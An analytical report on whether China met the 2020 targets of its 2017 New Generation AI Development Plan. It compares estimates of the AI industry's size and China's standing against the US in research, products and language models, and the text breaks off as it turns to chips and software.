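# China's 2017 target to match the world's leading AI countries by 2020

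## What did the plan promise for 2020?

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan sets out the goals of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, for Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It has three steps, which end in 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, Chinese AI was to match the world's advanced level. The core AI industry, meaning businesses whose main products are AI, was to exceed 150 billion yuan, about $22 billion at the time, and the related industries it drives were to exceed 1 trillion yuan.

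DigiChina published the whole text in English within two weeks, as *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina, a project that began at the think tank New America and is now at Stanford University, translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. Its translation is careful but departs from the Chinese in a few places, one of which affects the meaning of the 2020 target.

### Who issued it, and with what force

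At least fifteen central agencies helped draft the plan, according to DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020), but the Ministry of Science and Technology drove the work. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that the ministry was losing influence and using AI to stay relevant. The plan links AI to virtually every other major science programme and places its implementation office inside the ministry.

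A State Council plan is an instruction to officials, not a law. The State Council of China sent the Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), to every provincial government and ministry as a "notice" asking them to carry it out conscientiously. Under China's rules on official documents (available in Chinese as the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*), an "order" promulgates regulations, while a notice passes on matters that lower bodies have to carry out. So a provincial governor had a duty to act on the plan, but a company that ignored it broke no law, and the text contains no penalty for a missed figure.

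The AI figures also rank below the numbers in China's five-year plans, the main instruments of Chinese planning. The current plan, for 2026 to 2030, has 20 main indicators, 8 "binding" and 12 "expected" (People's Daily, *20项主要指标，描绘未来五年中国发展新图景*, 2026). The 2017 AI figures have neither label. The planning law that China adopted in March 2026 would have changed little for them. According to the text compiled in Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), the law covers the five-year plans and requires narrower national plans to follow them.

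### The three steps

| Step | Technology goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with the world's advanced level | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading overall | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

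The plan called for China's AI technology to keep pace with the *xianjin* ("advanced") level by 2020. It used a different word, *lingxian* ("leading"), for the later targets, which applied to some of the technology by 2025 and all of it by 2030. The 2020 target was therefore to catch up, and the plan did not promise that China would be ahead by then.

The plan's targets require the core AI industry to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and about 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. The rate needed before 2020 can't be calculated from the plan, because it gives no figure for 2017. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) supplied an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan from the market researcher iiMedia. From that starting point, the industry would have had to grow tenfold in three years, more than doubling every year, before growth slowed to 22%. Perhaps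 the drafters did want such rapid early growth, but it seems at least as likely that they defined the industry more broadly than iiMedia did and so started from a higher figure.

Four central agencies, including the science ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), had already set a parity target in May 2016. Their three-year AI plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, aimed for "international parity" in overall technology and industry, several world-leading companies and a market "at the 100-billion level", all by 2018. Fourteen months later, the State Council extended the deadline for parity to 2020.

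### Where China stood in 2017, by the drafters' own account

The plan opens by assessing China's position in AI. China was second in the world in AI papers published and invention patents granted. Its speech and image recognition were "world-leading", and surveillance systems, robots and driverless vehicles were gradually coming into practical use. It also lists the country's large stores of data and huge demand for applications as advantages.

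The plan then lists China's weaknesses. China had far too few top researchers, and its companies and institutes had not built product ecosystems or supply chains with international influence. The English translation describes China as "lacking major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. The Chinese text is blunter, particularly about chips, because it says both that China lacks major original results and that the gap with developed countries is fairly large in all these areas. *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, separately estimated China's AI capabilities at about half of America's, using an index its author had built.

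This stocktaking is useful for scoring the target. If speech and image recognition already led the world in 2017, then good results in those two fields in 2020 cannot show that the country had caught up, and neither can a high rank in papers and patents. The goal only means something if it covers the weak areas as well. (By the same logic one of the 2025 goals, that "some" technologies should be world-leading, had come true eight years early.)

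### The 2020 step, clause by clause

The plan's main promise for 2020 was that China's "overall" AI technology and applications would be in step with the world's advanced level. The Chinese verb, *tongbu*, means to be synchronous. Because the promise covers the "overall" level, doing well in only a few fields would not meet the target. The clause doesn't specify a comparison country or a measure.

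Read literally, "the world's advanced level" could mean the level of many rich countries, and the drafters' stocktaking compared China with "developed countries" in general. Officials and state media soon read the phrase more strictly. The day after the release, Wang Zhigang, the science ministry's party secretary and a vice-minister, repeated the stocktaking almost word for word in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua (Chen, Yu and Hu, *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*), but he said the gap was with "the world's leading countries". *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030* (2017), from the state broadcaster CGTN, went further and named the United States. The strict reading is better because the responsible ministry presented the goal that way at the time.

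Even so, countries' overall levels in AI are hard to compare. Triolo and Webster pointed out that many applications depend on data from one language or place. A Chinese company might build the world's best language software for Chinese users and have nothing to sell in other languages.

The plan sets three groups of more detailed goals under its headline target. The first group is scientific. The plan promises "important progress" in theory and core technology, listing favoured fields such as swarm intelligence (many simple agents solving a problem together), and landmark results in AI models, core devices, high-end equipment and basic software.

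The second group of targets covers industry. China's AI industry was to enter the international "first echelon" in competitiveness (*diyi fangzhen*, the first block of a marching formation). This means joining the leading group, but the plan doesn't specify a rank within it or list the other members. China was also to have initial technical standards and "several" world-leading AI companies. The drafters used *lingxian* ("leading") for 2020 only when describing these companies, so they set a higher goal for the best companies than for the technology as a whole.

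The plan set two financial targets for 2020. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan, and the related industries it "pulls along" (*daidong*) were to exceed 1 trillion yuan. DigiChina's English translation reverses this relationship by describing the core industry as "exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries", which sounds as if the core industry itself might reach 1 trillion. The plan uses the same construction for 2025 and 2030, where DigiChina translated the larger figure as a separate sum for related industries.

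On the natural reading, the 1 trillion yuan does not include the core industry, and the two figures add up to 1.15 trillion. OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, also lists them separately. The plan does not expressly exclude the core industry from the larger figure, but the totals under the two readings differ by at most 15%.

The phrase "pulls along" creates a much larger uncertainty. If a carmaker adds a driver-assistance system, the plan has no rule for whether to count all of the carmaker's sales as a related industry or only the part that AI made possible. The plan also doesn't specify what "scale" measures. TOP500 (2017), a site that tracks supercomputers, took the 1 trillion as value "to the overall economy". The State Council of China's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017),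 described the 2030 core figure as "total output value", which is closer to sales. One measure can be several times the other for the same companies.

The third group concerns the environment for AI. China was to gather a number of high-level experts and research teams, and to establish the first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". It was also to open up new applications in important fields. The Chinese text is slightly more ambitious here, with the applications to be rolled out "fully". Triolo and Webster thought the early attention to law and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", though the 2020 goal for it was very modest.

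### A target and not a forecast

Much of the early coverage presented these goals as predictions. Ma (2017), in *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard*, wrote in the state-run China Daily that the industry "is expected to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020". TOP500 called the figure a government estimate. But the State Council set it as a minimum that it wanted officials and companies to exceed, whereas a forecast is an attempt to identify the most likely outcome and is wrong if the result is far above or below it.

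In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Zeng (2020) found forecasts of the industry's size in 2020 that ranged from 40 to 160 billion yuan, most of them far below the plan's 150 billion. The plan's own numbers probably did not come from a model of the industry. Its translators later suggested, in DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, that the drafters might concede that their targets were "educated guesses".

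Rogier Creemers, then at the Leiden Asia Centre, argued in the 2017 DigiChina analysis that the plan is "not a moonshot". The Apollo programme had one goal, to put someone on the Moon and bring them back, and anyone could see whether it had succeeded. Creemers compared the AI plan to a letter to Santa, a long list of wishes that said little about how to achieve them beyond spending money. He traced this to an old habit in Chinese planning. The leadership names one fundamental problem for the era (at the time, high material needs and lagging productivity) and derives from it many layers of smaller problems to solve. He thought some phrases were there only to satisfy particular agencies. He also warned against dismissing the plan, because leaders commit real political capital and considerable resources to such documents.

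Creemers's co-authors thought more highly of the plan as a programme. Elsa Kania saw an extensive, detailed and well-funded agenda that might eventually enable China to overtake the United States. Creemers's view fits the 2020 goals better, because they are short and loosely defined. The detail Kania had in mind is in the long task list later in the plan.

The looseness may have been useful. Zeng argues that the central government keeps such slogans vague on purpose, so that provinces and ministries can fit their own projects under them. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) reaches a similar view by counting words. In English, the strategic objectives take up 530 words and the task list 6,704. An ordinary mayor can do little with the objectives but can pick projects from the task list. On this account, officials learned from the headline goals that they should now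 be seen working on AI. The 2020 DigiChina article judged the plan no vaguer than other countries' AI strategies.

Missing the target would not prove that the plan failed, since a target that is set too high can still spur people to act. A reported success needs more checking than a forecast that came true, because the officials who measure the industry belong to the system that the target was meant to motivate. They could also have met the target by counting more generously, since "core", "related" and "scale" were undefined.

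### Which clauses could fail

| How to check | Clauses of the 2020 step |
|---|---|
| With a number, once someone has fixed the definitions | Core AI industry over 150 billion yuan; related industries over 1 trillion yuan |
| By judgement | Technology and applications in step with the advanced level; industry in the first echelon; several world-leading companies; landmark results in models, devices, equipment and software; AI as an important new source of growth |
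| Too vague to fail | "Important progress" in theory; initial standards and service systems; a better environment for AI; a number of high-level teams; first norms and rules in some areas; AI as a new way to improve people's lives |

The bottom row is the longest. A single published set of ethical principles would satisfy the clause on norms, and China would almost certainly have a number of good AI research teams by 2020. MIIT set firmer goals for particular products in its own action plan in December 2017.

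In the last part of the plan, the State Council ordered annual and mid-term evaluations of its own work, along with "dynamic adjustment" of the goals as the technology changes. The OECD's entry lists the plan as not evaluated.

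## Did the AI industry reach 150 billion and 1 trillion yuan?

By most estimates, China's core AI industry passed 150 billion yuan in 2020. The related industries probably did not reach 1 trillion yuan, since the only consultancy that estimated their size separately put it at 569 billion. Both conclusions are uncertain, and published estimates of the Chinese AI industry's size in 2020 range from about 43 billion to 325 billion yuan.

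The government never settled whether the targets were met. MIIT had publicly adopted both, and its chief engineer, Zhang Feng, repeated them in May 2018, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to exceed over 1 trln by 2020* (2018). But the ministry does not appear to have published a full-year figure for 2020, or any figure for related industries.

### The counts for 2020

Two MIIT vice-ministers gave figures in 2020, but neither figure covered the whole of that year. In September, Wang Zhijun told an expo in Chongqing that the core industry had reached 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). Ten weeks later, Liu Liehong gave a figure of 77 billion yuan for the first six months of 2020, according to China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020).

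CAICT, a research institute under the same ministry, gave a far larger estimate of 303.1 billion yuan for the AI industry in 2020. That was up 15.1% from the year before and nearly 30% of the world market, as Xinhua (2021) reported in January 2021. In July CAICT gave the estimate in dollars, as $43.4 billion out of $156.5 billion worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021). The Shenzhen AI Industry Association gave a slightly higher estimate of 325.1 billion yuan, according to Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper*.

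The lowest figure came from the market researcher IDC and the computing supplier Inspur, which expected China's AI market to be worth $6.27 billion in 2020, or about 43 billion yuan (Xinhua, *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth*, 2020).

The consultancy iResearch published the only pair of figures comparable to the plan's two targets. Its *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) puts core AI products at 158.5 billion yuan in 2020 and related industries at 568.7 billion.

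| Source | Date | What it counts | 2019 (billion yuan) | 2020 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC and Inspur | December 2020 | AI market | – | about 43 (forecast) |
| MIIT, Wang Zhijun | September 2020 | Core AI industry, no definition given | 51 | – |
| MIIT, Liu Liehong | November 2020 | Core AI industry, no definition given | – | 77 (first half only) |
| iResearch | January 2022 | Core AI products | 115.7 | 158.5 |
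| CAICT | January 2021 | AI industry | 263 (implied by growth rate) | 303.1 |
| Shenzhen AI Industry Association | 2021 | "Key" AI industry | 279 (implied by growth rate) | 325.1 |
| iResearch | January 2022 | Related products and services | 382.1 | 568.7 |

iiMedia Research's *2025年中国智能硬件市场发展状况与用户行为调查数据* gives 150 billion yuan for 2020 and forecasts 400 billion for 2025. These are exactly the plan's targets for those years, so iiMedia probably copied the targets and presented them as data, and its 2020 figure deserves no weight.

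### Working through the numbers

CAICT's growth rate implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019, five times the vice-minister's figure for that year. The ministry and its own institute must have been measuring different things.

Liu's half-year figure is harder to explain, but it seems much more likely that the ministry widened its count between September and November than that the industry tripled in a year. Doubling the figure gives 154 billion yuan for 2020, just over the target and up from 51 billion a year earlier. That estimate is probably not too high for the ministry's count, since the second half of 2020 was probably no weaker than the first, when the pandemic had shut much of the economy. But CAICT measured growth of 15% for that year and iResearch 37%.

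Wang's figure can be checked against a baseline for 2016. The news site OpenGov Asia described the plan's 1 trillion yuan for 2030 as 100 times the 2016 level, which puts the core industry at about 10 billion yuan in 2016. To reach 150 billion by 2020, it had to grow fifteenfold in four years, or 97% a year. Wang's 51 billion for 2019 fits the baseline fairly well but implies growth of only about 72% a year. At that pace, the industry would have reached about 88 billion yuan in 2020. So if the baseline, Wang's figure and the target all refer to the same thing, China missed the target by a wide margin.

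CAICT's count has the opposite problem. If the AI industry it measures grew 15% a year, that industry would already have been worth almost 200 billion yuan in 2017, when the State Council issued the plan. Growth was probably faster in those early years, so the 2017 figure was probably smaller. Even so, 150 billion yuan by 2020 would have been an oddly easy target for an industry anywhere near that size.

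iResearch's core count is the closest match to what the plan describes. Its estimate of 158.5 billion yuan is 6% above the target of 150 billion, but it is based on expert interviews, desk research and iResearch's own model, so it can't be trusted to within 6%. The shortfall in related industries is much too large to be explained by that kind of error. Even with the core industry included, the total is only 727 billion yuan, and iResearch did not expect the related industries to pass 1 trillion until 2023.

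### What goes into each number

iResearch's core industry consists of computer vision, speech, conversational AI, machine learning (including self-driving), knowledge graphs, language processing and AI chips. Its related industries are the other hardware, software and services that customers buy in order to use those products. Suppose a bank buys a big-data platform that includes a machine-learning module. The module counts as core, and the parts of the platform that the bank needs to run it count as related. For machine learning as a whole, iResearch put the core products at 22.4 billion yuan in 2020 and the related purchases at 146.8 billion, more than six times as much.

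This is a fairly strict reading of the plan's "related industries", since it counts what AI's customers buy but not what they go on to produce. The same iResearch report contains a looser one, which assumes that AI could add 1.6% to the Chinese economy by cutting waste and expanding capacity. On a 2021 GDP of 110 trillion yuan, that comes to 1.76 trillion yuan, compared with 769.5 billion for related industries that year. Anyone who wanted to declare the 1 trillion yuan target met could have made a similar calculation for 2020, but the result would be only as reliable as the assumed 1.6%.

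CAICT counts much more as AI. Its breakdown for 2024, which TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) reported, has three layers:

- infrastructure, with 309.9 billion yuan of revenue
- models and frameworks, with 31.5 billion
- applications, with 566.5 billion, where AI phones, AI computers and connected vehicles drove the growth

AI models made up about 3% of the total. CAICT's 2020 figure may have had a different breakdown, but a count that includes consumer devices can easily be several times larger than one limited to AI software and chips.

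The breakdown is in revenue, which counts some money more than once. For example, a chip company might sell a chip for 100 yuan to a camera maker, which sells the finished camera for 300 yuan to an installer, which sells a face-recognition system for 500 yuan. If all three are AI companies, their combined revenue is 900 yuan, but their value added, the measure that goes into GDP, is at most 500. A wider count includes more suppliers and customers, so it has more of this double counting. iResearch's method should have less of it, because it is meant to separate the AI product from whatever surrounds it.

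Local governments have counted even more generously. The Xuhui District Government in Shanghai reported 45.3 billion yuan of output from "AI and related industries" in 2020, about a fifth of the city's total. That implies about 226 billion yuan for Shanghai alone, three-quarters of CAICT's figure for the whole country. Much of that output presumably comes from the related industries. Local totals like this are the closest thing to an official count of related industries for 2020, but they don't separate those industries from the core AI industry.

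### From 51 billion to 1.2 trillion

The official figures then rose quickly. In February 2023, MIIT official Ren Aiguang said the core industry had exceeded 500 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Nation's AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023). By that figure, China had passed the plan's 2025 target of 400 billion yuan three years early. In March 2026, MIIT minister Li Lecheng put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). China had therefore apparently passed the plan's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early.

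Part of this rise comes from a change in what MIIT counts. The ministry also said that the industry grew by 700% between 2019 and 2022. If it grew eightfold to reach 500 billion yuan, it must have started at about 63 billion, which is close to Wang's 51 billion and far below CAICT's 263 billion. But the 500 billion looks like a wide count, because iResearch had forecast only 248 billion for its core industry in 2022. The 700% almost certainly compares a narrow count in 2019 with a wide one in 2022. Measured from CAICT's figure for 2019, the growth would have been about 90%.

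The Global Times article also quotes a forecast that doesn't fit Ren's figure of 500 billion yuan. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under MIIT, expected the core industry to grow by 24.8% a year and exceed 600 billion yuan in 2026. The growth rate and the total both match iResearch's narrower series. At that rate, Ren's 500 billion would have doubled to 1 trillion by about the end of 2025.

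Officials also reuse a round number until the next one is ready, so growth rates calculated from these figures mean very little. *China to accelerate AI industry policies* (Ma, 2023) reports that Xu Xiaolan, a vice-minister, gave 500 billion yuan again in July 2023. The following January, the trade paper China Electronics News still gave 500 billion, now as the figure for 2023. The next figure, 900 billion, is CAICT's for 2024, but a CCID think-tank outlook cites it as the ministry's figure for September 2025. In Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), published on 2 December, the MIIT official Wei Wei repeated the 1.2 trillion that the minister had announced nine months before.

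There are three figures for 2023. Besides the 500 billion, China Daily (2024) reported 578.4 billion yuan, up 13.9%, from a study released at an expo in Tianjin. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) puts 2024 above 900 billion, up 24%, which implies about 730 billion for 2023. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is larger than iResearch's figure for the entire core industry in 2020.

CAICT's own figures are consistent from 2023 onwards. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) divides the 2025 total into 55% applications, 38% infrastructure and 7% models and frameworks, and gives a growth rate for each layer. If the total was about 1.27 trillion yuan, these shares and growth rates imply 2024 figures within a few billion yuan of CAICT's for each layer. So CAICT does not seem to have changed its method between 2024 and 2025, and most of the 40%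 rise probably came from higher sales of what it counts. Nearly half of the increase came from infrastructure, as companies bought chips and built data centres.

Some of the growth in applications may still be relabelling. When a phone maker adds an AI assistant to an existing model, the model becomes an AI phone even if the company sells no more handsets than before. Wei said that shipments of AI phones, AI computers and similar devices passed 100 million in the first half of 2026. At an assumed price of 3,000 yuan each, those devices would be worth more than 300 billion yuan, so CAICT's total depends heavily on whether it counts the whole price or a share of it.

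The headline figure rose 25-fold, from Wang's 51 billion yuan for 2019 to about 1.27 trillion for 2025. Roughly a factor of five reflects growth, since CAICT's own series rose almost fivefold over the same years. The other factor of five reflects wider counting, since CAICT's figure for 2019 was already about five times the ministry's. Even the fivefold rise may overstate growth, because CAICT could have widened its definition at some point between 2020 and 2023.

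The claim about the 2030 target is weaker for the same reason. Phone and car makers would seem to belong among the plan's related industries, but CAICT counts their AI products in the core industry. Without the application layer, the core industry was about 570 billion yuan in 2025, well above the 2025 target but far below 1 trillion. That figure is too low, because some applications are AI software that the plan would have counted as core. By the plan's definition, the core industry was therefore between 570 billion and 1.27 trillion yuan in 2025, so it is unclear whether it has passed the 2030 target.

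The cities' figures are hard to reconcile with the national one. Shanghai claimed more than 550 billion yuan for 2025 in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026), over 40% of CAICT's national total. Beijing is aiming for the same amount in 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*. Unless the national total jumps again in 2026, the two cities would leave little for Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong, which CAICT also ranks among the five largest AI regions.

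### A definition, nine years on

Chinese institutions are only now defining the AI industry. CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards, one to define the sector and one to identify AI companies. Official statisticians are also working on the problem. Zhu, Geng and He presented *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* as a poster at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Official Statistics. It describes an "urgent need" for a system to monitor the industry. Yunjie Geng works at the research institute of China's National Bureau of Statistics, and Zhu and He are at Zhejiang Gongshang University.

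They propose measuring the core industry first, and AI's use in other sectors only when "conditions mature". On that timetable, there will be no official figure for anything like the plan's related industries for some time.

They first count every company in 29 categories from China's standard industrial classification, which they sort into four groups (computing power, data services, algorithms and models, and smart devices). For companies outside those categories, they search the registered business descriptions for 110 keywords, such as "deep learning" and "speech recognition", and then ask government departments to confirm which of the matching companies do AI work.

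This would give statisticians a repeatable count, which none of the 2020 figures offered, but the count would be very broad. The 29 categories include chip factories, makers of complete computers, 3D-printer manufacturers, games and animation content, and consumer internet platforms. A factory that assembles ordinary laptops would count in full as part of the core AI industry. The keywords are also broad and include "database", "blockchain" and "computer", although the departmental check should remove some false matches.

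Zhu and colleagues tried the method on one region, presumably Zhejiang, since their list of industries carries that province's name. They published growth rates but no total in yuan. In 2024 the number of companies in the region's core AI industry rose by 14.7%. Revenue rose by 11.6%, less than half the 24% that CAICT reported for the whole country. Total profit fell by 2.1%. Profits from smart devices fell by 8.4%, and the computing-power companies made a loss, which Zhu and colleagues attributed partly to heavy earlier spending on research and development.

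## Was Chinese AI in step with the world's most advanced in 2020?

Chinese AI overall was not in step with the world's most advanced in 2020, if that means AI in the United States. Chinese companies had some of the world's best speech and face recognition, and Chinese researchers published nearly as many highly cited papers as Americans did. But they built their systems mostly on American chips and software, and most of the leading researchers worked in the United States. Chinese labs were also about a year behind in large language models, the technology used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

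Being "in step" could mean matching the leading countries in research, in products, or in the ability to build the chips and software that AI runs on. The 2017 plan covers all three, because its goals for 2020 include results in theory, applications, core devices and basic software.

China does better when compared with rich countries in general. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, by Richard Uber, an Air Force officer at the US National Intelligence University, ranked the Chinese AI industry second to the American one on evidence up to the end of 2020. It put China ahead in adoption, data, robot installations, journal papers and supercomputers. Like China, rich countries other than the United States mostly ran their AI on American chips and software. The United States is a harder standard to meet, but Chinese officials and state media soon adopted it.

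### Research and researchers

Tsinghua University's AI institute counted the papers in 44 leading journals and conferences from 2011 to 2020 for its *人工智能发展报告 2020* ("Report on Artificial Intelligence Development"). Americans published 33,255 and Chinese researchers 22,686, with every other country far behind. American papers averaged 45 citations and Chinese papers 32.

Those averages overstate China's standing. More than a quarter of the Chinese papers had an American co-author, and these joint papers averaged 51 citations, more than either country's papers overall. If the national averages include the joint papers, Chinese papers without an American co-author averaged only about 25 citations, compared with about 44 for American papers without a Chinese co-author.

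On the other hand, a ten-year total is a poor guide to where China stood at the end of the period. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle analyzed the most-cited 10% of AI papers year by year, as Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* reported in August 2019. Chinese authors accounted for 26.5% of these papers in 2018 and Americans for 29%. The American share was falling, and on that trend China would overtake the United States in 2020. The two countries were therefore close to level in recent, influential research.

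China was much further behind in producing the few ideas that changed the field. Lorand Laskai and Helen Toner reported in DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019) that deep-learning researchers could name one major recent contribution from a lab in China, and most struggled to name a second. That contribution was residual networks, a method for training very deep neural networks, which came from Microsoft's Beijing lab in 2015. The paper's lead author, Kaiming He, later moved to Facebook in California. The Tsinghua report lists the paper as the most cited in computer vision, with 66,187 citations, and credits it to Facebook.

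The Tsinghua institute also compared the countries in 20 subfields. China was close behind the United States in more than ten of them, including machine learning and language processing. It published more papers than the United States in multimedia and the internet of things, but lagged in robotics, knowledge engineering, human-computer interaction, computer graphics and the theory of computation. The institute counts robotics and knowledge engineering among the seven core subfields of AI, but not multimedia or the internet of things.

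Patents are much worse evidence than papers. China filed 389,571 of the world's 521,264 AI patent applications over the decade, or 74.7%, and 8.2 times as many as the United States, according to *Science award signals China's inroads on frontier of 'deep blue'* (Zhang, 2021). Yet in January 2018 the Wuzhen Institute, a think tank with government connections, wrote that China lagged behind the United States in most AI indicators, including patents (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018). China can hardly have gone from behind to eight times ahead in three years, so the two counts must measure different things, and neither measures the quality of the inventions.

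China lagged furthest behind in talent. The Tsinghua institute used a list of the most-cited scholars in each subfield, and 62.2% of them worked in the United States, more than six times as many as in China. Tsinghua was the only Chinese institution among the ten with the most such scholars. China had many AI specialists overall, with about 18,200 scientists and engineers at the end of 2017 against roughly 29,000 in the United States, but Scientific American reported that it ranked only sixth in top researchers. Laskai and Toner cite an estimate that almost three-quarters of the AI researchers trained in China ended up abroad.

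Lists based on ten years of citations favour established scholars, so they may have missed younger scholars in China. Even so, Zheng Nanning, who runs an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, thought in 2019 that China would need another five to ten years to match American and British innovation in basic theory and algorithms.

### Products

MIIT's action plan for 2018 to 2020, translated into English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), set numerical goals for AI products. Face recognition systems, for example, were to detect more than 97% of faces in complex, moving scenes and identify more than 90% correctly. Translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85% accurate. Speech, translation and image recognition products were all to reach an "internationally advanced level".

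In 2018 MIIT turned these goals into a contest, under the rules in CSET's *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation in the New Generation*. Companies applied to work on 16 kinds of technology, plus a category for anything else. MIIT would normally choose up to five applicants in each field, have outside experts test the results, and name up to three winners. But the Chinese application form promised companies that their performance figures would stay confidential, so outsiders cannot simply look up which ones reached 97%.

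The figures would be hard to interpret anyway. MIIT named no test for translation, and a system can easily score 85% on weather reports and 50% on poetry. The medical imaging goals set two different thresholds for the same measure. Systems were to detect more than 95% of common diseases with a false negative rate below 1%, but a false negative rate below 1% means detecting more than 99% of cases.

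The follow-up contest of 2021, which set goals for 2023, offers better evidence. Officials set higher goals in some fields, presumably because companies had met the earlier ones, and repeated the earlier goals in others.

| Measure | Goal for 2020 | Goal for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese speech recognition, average accuracy | 96% | 98% |
| Speech recognition at a distance | 92% | 95% |
| Recognising what the user wants | 90% | 95% |
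| Speed of a cloud training chip (16-bit) | 128 trillion operations per second | 128 trillion operations per second |
| Efficiency of that chip, per watt | over 1 trillion operations per second | at least 0.32 trillion |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of acoustic sensors | 70 dB | 70 dB |

This evidence is indirect, since planners sometimes raise a goal that nobody has met. But it fits what else is known. China was already strong in speech and face recognition in 2017. In tests by the US standards agency NIST in 2018 and 2019, Yitu and SenseTime were among the most accurate developers of face recognition.

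China was weaker in self-driving cars. In the 2018 contest, MIIT asked only that chips for these cars "narrow the gap" with the advanced level by 2020, not close it. In October 2020, Baidu started running self-driving taxis in Beijing with safety drivers on board, while Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service to the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel.

The best argument for parity is how quickly China put AI to use. Early in the pandemic, the speech company iFlytek built an automated caller that could screen up to 800,000 people a day for symptoms, according to Richard Uber. Alibaba's payments affiliate tested a "health code" app in Zhejiang on 11 February 2020. The app got 100 million queries on its first day, and within a week the government decided to take it nationwide. No Western country did anything similar at that speed. But the health code didn't need much advanced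 AI. It mostly matched people's location records with reports of infections, which required a great deal of data and a government willing to use it.

China also had strong companies. Zheng counted SenseTime, Megvii (the maker of Face++), iFlytek and Unisound among the world leaders in vision, speech and language. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, told Scientific American that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had become global leaders in AI, although "still not in the same tier" as Google and Microsoft. That is a reasonable summary of Chinese products as a whole, which matched the best in a few important markets but covered a somewhat narrower range.

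### Large language models

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It could translate, answer questions and write passable prose after seeing a few examples. CPM, the largest Chinese-language model at the end of that year, had 2.6 billion parameters. Huawei and its partners published PanGu-α, with 200 billion, in April 2021, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion, that June.

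| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| CPM | Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy | late 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion |

Measured by parameters, Chinese models went from 67 times smaller to ten times larger in little more than half a year, which is a good reason to distrust parameter counts.

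A model's ability also depends on how much text it learns from. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Huawei trained the largest PanGu-α on about 40 billion. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so Huawei used about 15% as much computation as OpenAI, even though its model was larger.

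Wu Dao 2.0 is hard to compare with GPT-3 for a different reason. It was a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. Most of its 1.75 trillion parameters were therefore unused for any given word, whereas GPT-3 used all of its parameters for every word. Google had already published a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, about nine times as many as GPT-3, but people did not take its size as evidence that it was nine times as capable.

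By the end of 2020, the target's deadline, no Chinese lab had published anything close to GPT-3. PanGu-α, a serious piece of engineering, came eleven months after GPT-3, a short enough delay that it could fairly be called keeping pace. Few people in 2017 expected language models to matter so much. MIIT had no category for them in its 2018 contest. It added one in the 2021 contest and asked for a model with at least 100 billion parameters by 2023.

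### Chips and software

Chinese experts were themselves worried about the tools. Laskai and Toner report that the mood was gloomy when the country's leading AI scientists met in Suzhou for an awards ceremony in December 2018. Li Deyi, president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, said that everyone mainly wanted to talk about China's weaknesses.

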